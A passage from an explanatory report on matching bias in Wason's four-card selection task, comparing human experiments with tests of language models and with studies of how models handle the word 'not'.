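| Experiment and cards | Antecedent matching index | Consequent matching index | Logic index |
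|---|---|---|---|
| First, implicit | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Second, implicit | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Second, explicit | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Explicit negation reduced both matching indices to about two-thirds of their previous size, but all three scores in the bottom row were still reliably above zero. The positive logic index differs from the 1996 result, in which logic had no reliable effect. Stahl and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been better educated than the nursing students in the earlier study.

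The card counts for the first experiment show where the consequent index comes from:

| Rule | People | Chose the 3 | Chose the 4 | Difference per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 336 | 169 | 63 | 0.32 |
| If A then not 3 | 300 | 168 | 53 | 0.38 |
| If not A then 3 | 341 | 155 | 113 | 0.12 |
| If not A then not 3 | 349 | 175 | 116 | 0.17 |

The last column averages 0.25, as reported. However, the same calculation does not reproduce the published indices for the second experiment, and the reason is unclear. The card counts from that experiment give about 0.16 and 0.20 with implicit negation, and about 0.06 and 0.10 with explicit negation. (The paper lists one group as 205 people, but the other statistics imply 305, so the calculation uses 305.) If the counts are right, explicit negation removed at least half of the bias, not just a third. The remaining bias is small, but with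 this many people it would still be reliably above zero.

The 1996 experiment by Evans and colleagues may have found no bias with explicit cards because only 32 people saw them. Stahl and colleagues calculated the experiment's statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If the bias was as large as the published indices suggest, the experiment had a 19% chance of detecting it on the letter cards and a 34% chance on the number cards. Reaching the conventional 80% would have taken 312 people for the letter cards and 129 for the number cards. The calculation probably understates the power a little, because each participant solved four puzzles, which gives a steadier score than one puzzle does. Even so, the 1996 result was weak evidence that the bias had gone completely.

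The two studies had similar results for implicit negation. Stahl and colleagues' antecedent index, rescaled to four puzzles per person, was 0.76 in both experiments, compared with 0.73 in 1996, so the web participants were not unusually prone to matching.

Evans's original theory has trouble explaining why the bias survives explicit negation, while theories that place the cause in the rule have trouble explaining why it weakens.

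### Whether people judge each card separately

If people judge the cards one by one, as Evans's original theory predicts, changing "If A then 3" to "If A then not 3" should make them choose the FC card more often, whether or not they also choose the A card.

Stahl and colleagues published how many people chose each of the 16 possible combinations of cards. The share who chose the FC card rose from 12% to 61% among people who chose the A, but hardly changed among those who did not, going from 35% to 39%. Almost all of the increase came from people who chose both named cards, most of whom chose no other card.

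This looks like evidence that people think about the A and the 3 as a pair, but it could also arise because people approach the puzzle differently. If some participants match and the rest click more or less at random, the two choices would go together across the whole group even if each matcher judged the cards separately, because the matchers would choose both named cards. Oaksford and Chater use a similar argument to defend their own model. They found that choices of different cards were associated across eight earlier experiments, and explained this by assuming that people have different ideas of how common the items are. Such differences are hard to rule out when each person does only one puzzle.

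### A model with a switch in strategy

Stahl and colleagues tried to settle the matter by fitting mathematical models to all 16 combinations. Their own model, from earlier work, divides responses into two types. In one, a person interprets the rule, draws inferences from it and chooses the combination of cards that follows. In the other, a person chooses each card with a fixed probability, regardless of the rest. The second type can represent guessing or separate judgements of each card's relevance.

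They measured how far each model's predictions were from the data with a statistic called *G*², which should be close to the model's degrees of freedom if it fits well. A model containing only independent choices fitted badly in the first experiment, with a *G*² of 691 against 44 degrees of freedom. The full model was much closer but still inadequate. Its *G*² was 23 in the first experiment, 33 in the implicit groups of the second and 61 in the explicit groups, each against 12 degrees of freedom. Oaksford and Chater's revised model also fitted poorly.

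The researchers then added to their model the possibility that a person might switch to testing the opposite of the rule. The *G*² values fell to 6, 16 and 15, with 9 or 10 degrees of freedom, so the researchers no longer had reason to reject the model. About three-quarters of responses came from inference and a quarter from independent choices. The independent choices showed hardly any sign of matching, so the inferences accounted for the bias.

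In the first experiment, the estimated probability of a switch among people who drew inferences was 0 for "If A then 3", 1.00 for "If A then not 3", 0.99 for "If not A then 3" and 0.08 for "If not A then not 3". The model also indicated that people often read a rule with a negated antecedent as if it implied its inverse. For example, they take "If not A then not 3" to mean "If A then 3". The inverse supplies what the negative test strategy lacked. When someone applies both steps, every rule ends up as the same test:

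| Rule | How the person reads it | Switches to the opposite? | What the person tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | As stated | No | If A then 3 |
| If A then not 3 | As stated | Yes | If A then 3 |
| If not A then 3 | If A then not 3 | Yes | If A then 3 |
| If not A then not 3 | If A then 3 | No | If A then 3 |

People usually test "If A then 3" by choosing the A and the 3, so they could match on all four rules while still taking account of every "not". Only some people reason this way, and fewer do so when the antecedent is negated, which fits the smaller matching effects on those rules.

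The good fit makes this explanation credible but doesn't prove it. The researchers added the switch after the original model had failed, and allowed its probability to differ from rule to rule. The model can therefore be used to estimate where people appear to switch, but not to explain why. If "not" triggers the switch, a rule with two negations should trigger it at least as often as a rule with one, yet the estimate for "If not A then not 3" was close to zero. Stahl and colleagues also caution that every mathematical version of a theory contains extra assumptions, so the models that failed may have fit poorly because of those assumptions and not because the theories were wrong.

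Their model only partly explains why explicit cards reduce matching. With those cards, the estimated probability of a switch fell from 0.93 to 0.63 for "If A then not 3" and from 0.66 to 0.34 for "If not A then 3". People given a negated antecedent also relied more on inference and less on independent choices, perhaps because they were less confused. But this redescribes the reduction in the model's terms, and it is still unclear why the wording on a card should affect which hypothesis a person tests.

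### The relevance side's reply

Evans eventually accepted that reasoning affects which cards people choose. In 2010, he and a colleague reanalysed a 2003 experiment that had tracked people's eye movements as they solved the puzzle. They found that people looked at the matching cards for roughly the same length of time whatever the cards' logical role, but how often people chose those cards depended strongly on that role.

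Stahl and colleagues' counts contain a similar contrast. The A is named in both "If A then 3" and "If not A then 3", but 72% of people chose it for the first rule and only 33% for the second. If the A attracts the same attention both times, something besides attention must affect whether people choose it. Evans and his colleague concluded that a card has to attract attention before people will consider choosing it, and that they then reason about whether to turn it over.

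This revision keeps the first stage of Evans's theory but drops the claim that people merely rationalize in the second. It greatly weakens the evidence about pairs, because people who have noticed the A and the 3 can go on to reason about them together. A quick first stage also has some independent support from another team, which found that people chose more matching cards when they had only two seconds to respond to each card. If matching came entirely from a chain of inferences about the rule's opposite, time pressure should reduce matching by making the chain harder to complete.

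The revised theory still has to explain why some matching remains with explicit negation, even though all four cards should then attract attention. Evans could attribute this to the switch in strategy that he and Over had proposed. His account would then resemble that of Stahl and colleagues, who describe their model as a mathematical version of his later theory with the switch added.

### Later experiments on contrast sets

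Later tests of the contrast-class account varied how common the items were, to separate the effect of a category's size from the effect of its name. Hiroshi Yama did this in 2001 and found more support for a matching heuristic. Oaksford and Moussakowski (2004), in *Negations and natural sampling in data selection*, repeated Yama's study with Western participants and obtained the same result. When they instead showed people 50 cards one at a time, in proportions that reflected how common each type was, people's choices followed the contrast sets rather than the names. The two results suggest that people use information about frequency when they experience it directly, but make little use of it in the ordinary four-card puzzle. This is a problem for the contrast-class account because psychologists usually observe matching in the ordinary puzzle.

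Vance and Oaksford (2021), in *Explaining the Implicit Negations Effect in Conditional Inference*, studied a related effect in tasks where people draw conclusions instead of choosing cards. Suppose the rule is "if not A, then not 2". In an earlier experiment, 61% of people concluded "not A" when told "not 2", but only 11% did so when told "7". According to most explanations, people don't recognize 7 as a case of "not 2". Vance and Oaksford argue that the response depends on what people believe about the particular alternative, such as 7.

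In their first experiment, 272 people considered the rule "If it is not a cat, then it is not black" about the animals a vet sees. They drew conclusions from the rule before and after looking at 50 photographs of cats, dogs and rabbits. Of the 30 animals that were not cats, 25 were not black, but 5 of the 8 dogs were black. Someone who has learned this should readily conclude "not black" from "not a cat", but hesitate to conclude it from "a dog". White animals were about as likely not to be cats as non-black animals in general, so "white" should support the conclusion "not a cat" almost as well as "not black" does. Both "dog" and "white" are implicit negations and the rule mentions neither, so difficulty recognizing implicit negation would affect both.

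Across three experiments, Vance and Oaksford created and removed the effect by changing the frequencies people learned. This is good evidence that contrast sets can influence how people reason with "not", but weaker evidence about letters and numbers on cards, where participants have no recent experience of one alternative differing from another.

### An observation that would decide between the views

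The rule "If not A then 3" is a good test of the negative test strategy, because testing the opposite and matching can lead to different cards. A person who reads the rule as stated and tests its opposite will choose the B and the 4, neither of which the rule names. In Stahl and colleagues' first experiment, 12% of people given this rule chose that pair, and as many chose the A and the 3. Only 4% of people given "If A then 3" chose the correct pair for that rule, the A and the 4, even though the rule names the A. If people simply tended to pick named items, the pair with no named card would be the rarer choice.

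Experimenters could also tell people that the rule does not apply to cards with an A. This instruction doesn't mention numbers, but it should keep people from replacing the rule with its inverse. If matching comes from the inverse combined with a switch in strategy, people should start choosing the 4 instead of the 3. If it comes from "not" and "if" directing attention to particular cards, they should still prefer the 3, because it is still the number in the rule. Giving each person many such puzzles would also show whether individuals choose cards in pairs or the pattern appears only when researchers combine results from different kinds of people.

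Optimal data selection needs a different test, one that changes the frequencies but keeps the wording the same. Suppose people look through a pack and learn that nine in ten cards have a 3. For the rule "If A then 3", the 4 would then be the more informative number card, although the rule names the 3. People seeking information should choose the 4, while people who match should choose the 3.

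## Whether language models pick the matching cards

Some language models tend to pick the cards that a rule names, whether or not the rule says "not". The best evidence comes from Abe and colleagues, who gave nine models all four forms of rule. When they answered directly, all five instruction-tuned models preferred the item named in the consequent, often by a wider margin than people do. Three of the four reasoning models showed almost no such preference. The experiment did not include the most capable models, and the order of the cards may have produced some of the effect.

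### Earlier tests with affirmative rules

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with five models, including Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2. Both people and models had to choose exactly two of the four cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The models were right more often than people and made fewer matching errors, which here meant choosing the TA and TC cards. However, they more often made the error of choosing the FA card together with one of the consequent cards.

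This does not establish that models are less prone to matching. The example rules are affirmative, so choosing TA and TC could be either matching or confirming. The task also requires choosing two cards, which rules out choosing the A card alone, one of people's most common responses.

The scoring method affected the errors too. The researchers did not ask the models to write an answer. They calculated how probable each model considered each possible answer, then corrected for answers that are probable whatever the question. Seals and Shalin (2023), in *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models*, used the same correction, which chooses the answer with the highest value of

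*P*(answer | question) / *P*(answer | baseline prompt).

Without this correction, the errors that Lampinen and colleagues observed were in some cases closer to those of people.

Seals and Shalin tested 350 problems, mainly on four small models with about 7 billion parameters each. These models solved about 30% of problems with social rules, such as who may drink alcohol, compared with 70% or more for people. The researchers also tried describing the front of each card, the back or both, but this did not improve overall performance.

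Other early results suggest that a model's wrong answers often have little to do with human bias. In one example from *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), the rule was that a card with a multiple of 4 has yellow on the other side. GPT-4 chose the 16 and yellow cards, as a matcher would, but it also chose the 50 and the 30, and left out the red and green cards, which could have broken the rule. Its explanation suggests that it treated the rule as meaning that only multiples of 4 could have yellow on the back, so even its choice of the yellow card may not have been due to matching. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) gave each model twelve tasks from psychology, ten times each, and also found that most wrong answers did not follow the human pattern. The same model often gave different answers to the same task.

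### Nine models and four forms of rule

Abe and colleagues published their experiment in March 2026. They started with 20 deontic and 20 descriptive rules, all affirmative, which they wrote with the help of another language model and corrected by hand. They then added "not" to the antecedent, the consequent or both, so each rule had four forms, including the original, for a total of 160 problems. In the deontic rules, an affirmative consequent was an obligation ("the visitor must enter the room") and a negated one was a prohibition ("the visitor must not enter the room"). They left out permissions because nobody can break a rule that only allows something, so no card would be worth turning over.

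The researchers tested nine models whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The instruction-tuned models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B. The number before each B is the model's approximate parameter count in billions. The models could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained both correct cards and no others.

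In one of the deontic problems, the rule was that if the car was not in front of the building, a lawyer had to file a document with the court. The four cards were:

| Card | Role | Does the rule name it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Car in front of the building | FA | Yes |
| 2. Car in the parking lot | TA | No |
| 3. Lawyer filing | TC | Yes |
| 4. Document not filed | FC | No |

The rule doesn't apply when the car is in front of the building, so card 1 is irrelevant. The cards to turn over are 2 and 4, because a car in the parking lot together with an unfiled document would break the rule. Five of the nine models gave this answer. Gemma-3-27B chose cards 1 and 4, and Llama chose 1, 3 and 4. Both picked card 1, which shows the car where the rule mentions it, and left out card 2, which shows the car where the rule applies.

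These two errors look like matching on the antecedent, but no model chose the full matching pair, cards 1 and 3. Gpt-oss-20b chose cards 2 and 3. Abe and colleagues consider this choice compatible with both matching and confirmation, but it is exactly the confirming pair, and only one of the two cards matches. Matching was clearer in a descriptive problem with the rule that if a card does not show a musical note, its other side does not have a word for a feeling. All three Gemma models chose the musical note and the word "Sad", the two cards that show what the rule names. The correct cards were "Sad" and a percent sign.

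"Sad" does not appear in the rule, so the models must have linked it to feelings. In this experiment, then, models can match a card to the rule by meaning as well as by shared words.

### Why the researchers favour matching

Abe and colleagues compared the two explanations in two steps, much as Evans and Lynch had done with people. They first checked whether models chose TC more often than FC, as confirmation bias predicts. On the deontic rules, gpt-oss-20b did the opposite, choosing TC in 30% of problems and FC in 70%. Across all nine models and both types of rule, FC was the more frequent choice in 17 of 18 comparisons, computed here from the published percentages. The exception was on descriptive rules, where Gemma-3-4B chose TC in 24% of problems and FC in 21%.

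The researchers then compared how often a model chose the card in each logical role when the rule named its item and when it did not. They found the results broadly consistent with matching, apart from some reversals among the reasoning models on descriptive rules. Of the 72 comparisons in their table, 45 go in the predicted direction, 13 go the other way and 14 are ties. Many of the ties come from models that solved nearly every deontic problem.

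The count gives a difference of 2.5 percentage points the same weight as one of 75, so it is a poor measure of the effect's size. The matching indices used for people are more informative here.

### The human indices applied to models

The table shows how to calculate the consequent matching index for Gemma-3-27B on descriptive rules. A and 3 stand for whatever items the rule names.

| Rule | Chose the named card (3) | Chose the unnamed card (4) | Difference |
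|---|---|---|---|
| If A then 3 | 90% | 0% | 0.90 |
| If A then not 3 | 95% | 0% | 0.95 |
| If not A then 3 | 50% | 10% | 0.40 |
| If not A then not 3 | 65% | 5% | 0.60 |

The average is (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.60) / 4, or about 0.71. The first two rows show the same pattern that Wason and Evans found in 1975. Adding "not" to the consequent hardly changed the model's choices, so it got every "If A then 3" problem wrong and at least 90% of the "If A then not 3" problems right.

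The next table gives the results for all nine models, with the four reasoning models first. The accuracy figures come from Abe and colleagues, and the indices are this report's own calculations from their results for the basic prompt, which contained no worked examples.

| Model | Deontic: correct | Deontic: antecedent index | Deontic: consequent index | Descriptive: correct | Descriptive: antecedent index | Descriptive: consequent index |
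|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 0.15 | 0.45 | 40% | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70% | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 53% | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 60% | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18% | −0.05 | 0.21 | 13% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 59% | −0.31 | 0.20 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.71 |
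| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0.18 | 0.58 | 53% | −0.11 | 0.34 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 0.03 | 0.79 | 21% | 0.55 | 0.48 |

All ten consequent indices for the instruction-tuned models are positive, and six are above the 0.25 that Stahl and colleagues found in people. The antecedent indices are much less consistent. Some models also resemble people in how they treat a negated antecedent. On descriptive rules with an affirmative antecedent, Gemma-3-27B strongly preferred the named item (0.90 and 0.95). When the antecedent was negated, the model preferred the unnamed item (−0.50 and −0.40), the logically relevant one. People do the same, though less strongly.

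Unlike in people, deontic content did not reliably reduce matching in the models. It reduced matching in Gemma-3-27B, whose consequent index was 0.11 on deontic rules and 0.71 on descriptive ones. But gpt-oss-20b, Llama and OLMo all matched more on the deontic rules.

### Whether reasoning removes the preference

Asking an instruction-tuned model to think step by step did not consistently remove the bias, although the reasoning models' low indices might suggest that working through the problem does. The table compares the consequent indices, again computed for this report, with and without that request.

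| Model | Deontic: direct answer | Deontic: step by step | Descriptive: direct answer | Descriptive: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.23 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

When the models wrote out their steps, matching fell sharply in Llama but rose in Gemma-3-27B, whose accuracy on deontic rules also dropped from 78% to 63%. Doing so therefore does not guarantee that a model will properly consider the cards the rule does not name.

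Among the reasoning models, only gpt-oss-20b showed clear matching, and only on deontic rules. The matching disappeared when the prompt included two solved examples, one with a deontic rule and one with a descriptive rule. The model's consequent index fell from 0.45 to −0.06, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 91%. The examples had different correct answers from the problem that followed, so the model could not solve it by copying them.

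### Why reasoning models sometimes reversed the pattern

On descriptive rules, the reasoning models chose the FA and TC cards slightly more often when the rule did not name them, which is the opposite of matching. For example, Qwen3-32B's consequent index of −0.08 is a net difference of six card choices over 80 problems.

The errors behind the differences follow a pattern, however. The four models almost always chose the TA card and usually chose the FC card, but they often added a third, frequently TC. They added TC mostly when the antecedent was negated. On average, the models chose TC in 43% of descriptive problems with a negated antecedent and 6% of those with an affirmative one.

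The prompt may have caused this. Unlike the instructions for the classic puzzle, the sample prompt that Abe and colleagues printed does not explain what can be on each side of a card. In the earlier example, the rule was about cards that do not show a musical note, and one of the four cards had the word "Fast" on it. "Fast" is not a musical note, so if the rule applies to whichever side is visible, a word for a feeling on the back would break it. It would then make sense to turn that card over, and both gpt-oss models did.

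This explanation is incomplete, because if any item could be on the back, models should also have turned over the FA card for rules of the form "If not A then 3", and they rarely did. Still, the explanation is a reason not to treat every extra card as a failure of logic, and it means the reasoning models' low descriptive scores probably understate how well they reason.

### Matching and correct choices

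On rules with a negated consequent, the matching FC card is also a correct choice. This affects how to interpret a high score more than it affects the indices. A model that reasons properly should choose the FC card equally often whether or not the rule names it. On descriptive rules, the five instruction-tuned models chose it in 66% of problems when the rule named it and in 22% when it did not. The models also chose the TC card more often when the rule named it (53% of problems, compared with 12%), even though that card is never correct under the standard interpretation of the task.

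### Other explanations for the preference

The order of the cards is a more serious concern. In all five problems that Abe and colleagues printed with numbered cards, the named items are cards 1 and 3. If the rest of the dataset has the same order, a model that favours the third card would appear to match on the consequent. Position can't explain all of the apparent matching, because the models often switched from card 1 to card 2 when the antecedent was negated. But it could account for part of the consequent index, where the evidence for matching is strongest, and the published results aren't enough to separate the effect of position from matching.

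Some of the cards are also unsuitable for a clean test. "Document not filed" contains an explicit negation, and explicit negations weaken matching in people. Other cards only loosely represent the case they stand for. In a problem with the rule "If it is sunny, then the guard is obliged to unlock the door", the FC card was "Guard leaving", but a guard can unlock a door and then leave. Three models chose the sunny card and the card with the guard unlocking the door, and they may not have classified "Guard leaving" as a case of failing to unlock it.

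The samples are also small. With 20 problems for each form of rule, a single answer changes a percentage by five points. The margin of error on an index could be as wide as 0.22 in either direction even if all 80 problems were independent, and they are not fully independent because each scenario appears in all four forms. An index of 0.71 is still clearly above zero, but many of the smaller ones are hard to tell from zero.

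The published percentages also cover each card separately, so they don't show how often a model chose a particular combination of cards. Stahl and colleagues used the frequencies of these combinations to test whether people think about cards in pairs.

Although the problems are new, they are based on Wason's task, which appears in many textbooks and web pages, so the models have probably seen its solution during training. A model that has memorized the standard answer may do well on familiar forms of the rule even if it can't handle unfamiliar ones. Memorization could hide a bias, or create one if the model applies the memorized answer to a rule with an added "not".

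### The advantage of deontic rules

All nine models did better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones with every type of prompt. Abe and colleagues report gains of 5 to 41.2 percentage points, although their table includes a gain of 45 points for Qwen3-14B. People also do better on deontic rules. Abe and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that models' reasoning depends on the domain.

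Seals and Shalin had already found a smaller advantage for social rules, but had no explicit test for which rules counted as social. Abe and colleagues instead classified rules by their wording, using terms such as "must" and "not allowed". This makes the categories clearer but does not isolate the effect of those terms, because the two sets of rules also differ in other ways. The deontic problems describe ordinary situations, some of their cards state the negation explicitly, and it is usually obvious what the other side of a card would show. The descriptive problems pair unrelated things, such as multiples of 3 and musical instruments, and their wording can give a careful reader reasons to turn over extra cards. That ambiguity could explain much of the gap for the reasoning models, which made most of their descriptive errors by choosing too many cards. Adding "must" to the descriptive rules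 while leaving the cards unchanged would test more directly whether deontic wording helps.

### Later tests on other models

In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are more widely used. In their problem, an airline agent must check that passengers flying outside the United States present a passport. The researchers told the models to treat the problem as new and not to draw on knowledge of well-known puzzles, though there is no way to know whether a model can do this.

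In English, GPT-4o answered correctly about 85% of the time, Claude 98% and Gemini 100%, compared with 19% of the people tested. In Russian, Claude and Gemini were always correct, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 45%, similar to the 49% of people who answered correctly. People usually do much better on deontic rules than the English-speaking participants did here, so the wording or the multiple-choice format may have made the problem unusually hard for them.

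Grander and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's errors in Russian as behaviour similar to confirmation bias. The only rule they tested is affirmative, so the errors could equally be matching. The high scores show that these models can solve an ordinary version of the task, but not what they would do if the rule said that passengers who are *not* flying abroad must *not* present a passport.

Despite the evidence against confirmation bias on the card task, *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports it in language models on another of Wason's puzzles, in which the participant has to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The participant sees that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, then proposes other sets and learns whether each one fits. People often propose only sets that fit their current guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and never find out that the rule is simply "increasing numbers". In this puzzle, the model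 has to generate its own tests instead of choosing among four cards, and the hidden rule has no negated item to match.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better test of matching would keep all four forms of rule but shuffle the cards so that the named items appeared equally often in every position. If the consequent index remained high, a preference for the third card could not be the cause. The prompt would state what each side of a card can show, and the rules would use invented or arbitrary items so that remembering a solution would help less. Half of the problems would have implicit negations on the cards and half explicit ones, as in the human experiments.

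The test would also need many more problems. With about 1,600 independent problems per model for each kind of card, the margin of error on an index would be at most 0.05. Publishing the full set of cards chosen in each answer would let other researchers compare the models with people in more detail than two averages allow.

It would be most useful to test current frontier models that can answer either directly or after extended reasoning. If such a model chose the matching cards only when it answered directly, matching would look like a first response that reasoning can correct. If it matched in neither condition, the bias found in 2026 would probably be a limitation of weaker models, at least on short puzzles. The rule "If not A then 3" is especially informative because both matching cards are wrong. A strong preference for that pair, wherever the cards appeared, would be hard to explain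 as correct reasoning, an attempt to confirm the rule or a habit of choosing certain positions.

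## Whether models miss the word "not" or register it and are overruled

Language models usually register the word "not", but it often shifts their preferences too little to change their answers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (*How Language Models Process Negation*, 2026) and Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) both concluded this from studying the internal workings of open models as well as their answers. The two teams disagree about why the effect is too weak. Both used ordinary questions and sentences instead of Wason's cards, so their results bear only indirectly on matching bias.

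### Early evidence that models ignore negation

Early tests suggested that models almost entirely ignored negation. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" or a similar word to 42,867 fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared a model's guesses for the two versions. Two prompts that differ only in whether a statement is negated form a polarity pair. Google's early model BERT completed both "birds can" and "birds cannot" with "fly". In 2020, Allyson Ettinger reported similar failures on small sets of sentences from psychology experiments. In 2023, Thinh Truong and colleagues concluded that newer models, including GPT-3, were still often insensitive to negation.

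In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) gave models nine sets of questions and unfinished passages and asked for either a correct answer or an incorrect one. As GPT-3 grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, it improved on the prompts that asked for a correct answer and got worse on those that asked for an incorrect one. Its average across the two kinds of prompt stayed near 50%.

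Larger models could do worse on the altered prompts without understanding negation less well. When there are two possible answers, a model that ignores the word "incorrect" chooses the same one for both prompts, so it gets exactly one of them right. If it gets 60% of the original questions right, it gets 40% of the altered ones right. If a larger version gets 90% of the originals right, it gets 10% of the altered ones right. The whole pattern would therefore appear if larger models knew more but still ignored that one word. The altered prompts also used words such as "incorrect" and "unnatural" rather than "not". Jang and colleagues suggested that large models treat a negation word as a grammatical error and answer the more familiar question.

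Even the earliest results included evidence that a model could learn to use negation. Kassner and Schütze also trained a version of BERT from scratch on artificial sentences saying that something was good, was not bad and so on, half of them negated. It could complete about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only about 20% of new ones. When they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. Labelling is easier than filling a blank because there are only two possible answers, but the model could not have labelled every sentence correctly without using the "not".

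### The effect of size and reasoning

Among more recent models, larger ones tend to handle negation better. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, gave models a passage from the web and a trivia question about it, then asked the same question with a negation. Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who set his guitar on fire at the 1967 Monterey Pop festival and when asked who did not. They call this error negation blindness, and measure how often a model gives the correct answer to the original question in response to both versions. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 did so 68% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 31% of the time with 405 billion.

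When models could answer in their own words, training a model to reason reduced repeated answers more than increasing its size did. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 repeated its answer on 47% of questions, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so on 38%. After Kim and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1,000 examples of detailed reasoning, its rate fell to 17%. Among questions it had first answered correctly, the rate fell from 53% to 20%. In one example, the trained model's output stated that Roy Keane had been sent off in a football match, then continued, "But wait, the question is asking which player was NOT sent off." OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a smaller advantage over the older GPT-3.5, with a rate of 35% compared with 43%.

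Asking a model to think step by step helped less consistently. It reduced GPT-3.5's average rate over four kinds of question from 40% to 35%, but increased the rate on yes-or-no questions. When GPT-3.5 had to fill in the name of a Swedish actress who didn't win an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*, it wrote that the actress did not win the award, and then answered "Ingrid Bergman", who did.

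"Blindness" describes that error poorly, because the model had restated the negation before giving the wrong answer. The test compares only the answers, so it can't distinguish a model that ignores "not" from one that registers it and still gives the familiar answer. The second possibility fits another of the study's findings, that models repeated themselves more when the answer was a well-known person or thing. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 31 percentage points higher for the most popular quarter of answers than for the least popular. If models ignored "not", they would repeat every answer they had learned, however famous.

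### Repeated answers in newer models

Yoon and colleagues built a much larger test of 105,048 polarity pairs from six existing collections of questions, which cover general knowledge, reasoning about invented people and places, and the contents of images. Each negated question contains "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They kept only the cases in which a model answered the original question correctly, then checked whether negating the question changed its answer. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", any answer except Madrid counts as a change. They also checked whether the new answer was the right kind of thing, in this case a city. The table shows the averages over the collections.

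| Model | Changed its answer | Repeated its answer | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 52.9% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.0% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

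(Llama and OLMo accept only text, so they did not answer the questions about images.)

Every model repeated its answer in more than a third of cases. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always suitable, so "not" rarely just confused it. Larger versions of Gemma changed their answers more often, which is again the opposite of the 2022 trend.

Open models repeated their original answer more often when they had given it a higher probability, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. What Yoon and colleagues call negation bias also made repetition more likely. A model tends to favour one reply to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" when the question is about capitals. Giving that reply avoids repeating the original answer unless the two are the same. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53% of cases when its original answer was not the favoured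 reply, and in 34% when it was.

The researchers do not report how much the models could reason before they answered. For the open models, they specify only that the model always took the most probable next token, and they give no reasoning settings for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. This omission is important because reasoning training reduced repetition so much in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The results may reflect quick answers and be a poor guide to what the same models do when they have time to think. Neither commercial model is its developer's most capable.

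### An odd question with many answers

"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question because almost any answer would be correct. Someone asked this might assume that the "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". If models do the same, they have registered the word and sensibly ignored it. The effect of confidence also fits this explanation, since a negated question looks more like a mistake when the fact is better known.

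Yoon and colleagues' checks on their questions don't resolve this objection. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen 126,756 pairs, and it rejected 17% of them for faults such as a negation with an unclear target. But they told it not to reject a question for being unusual or for having many valid answers. They also report no human answers to the same questions, so it is unclear how often people would say "Madrid".

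Other evidence suggests that the oddness of the questions is not the main cause, at least in smaller models. Kim and colleagues asked which team did not win the first Super Bowl, and offered four options that included the losing team, the Kansas City Chiefs. The question is natural, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B both chose the winners, the Green Bay Packers. Across all the multiple-choice questions, these two models repeated the original answer about 67% of the time. When they answered in their own words, where the negated question is usually odder, they repeated it only 34% and 28% of the time. If oddness were the main cause, they should have repeated it more often when answering in their own words.

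Negation bias is also hard to explain as models correcting a presumed mistake in the question. A model that ignored the "not" for this reason would answer "Madrid" whether or not "Madrid" was its favourite reply to negated questions. This argument is weaker if a model's favourite reply is also one that it gives with unusual confidence, which may be the case. The correction explanation is more plausible for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, which are probably better at inferring what a person meant to ask. Their repetition rates are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how often they mishandle "not".

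### How "not" can shift a preference without reversing it

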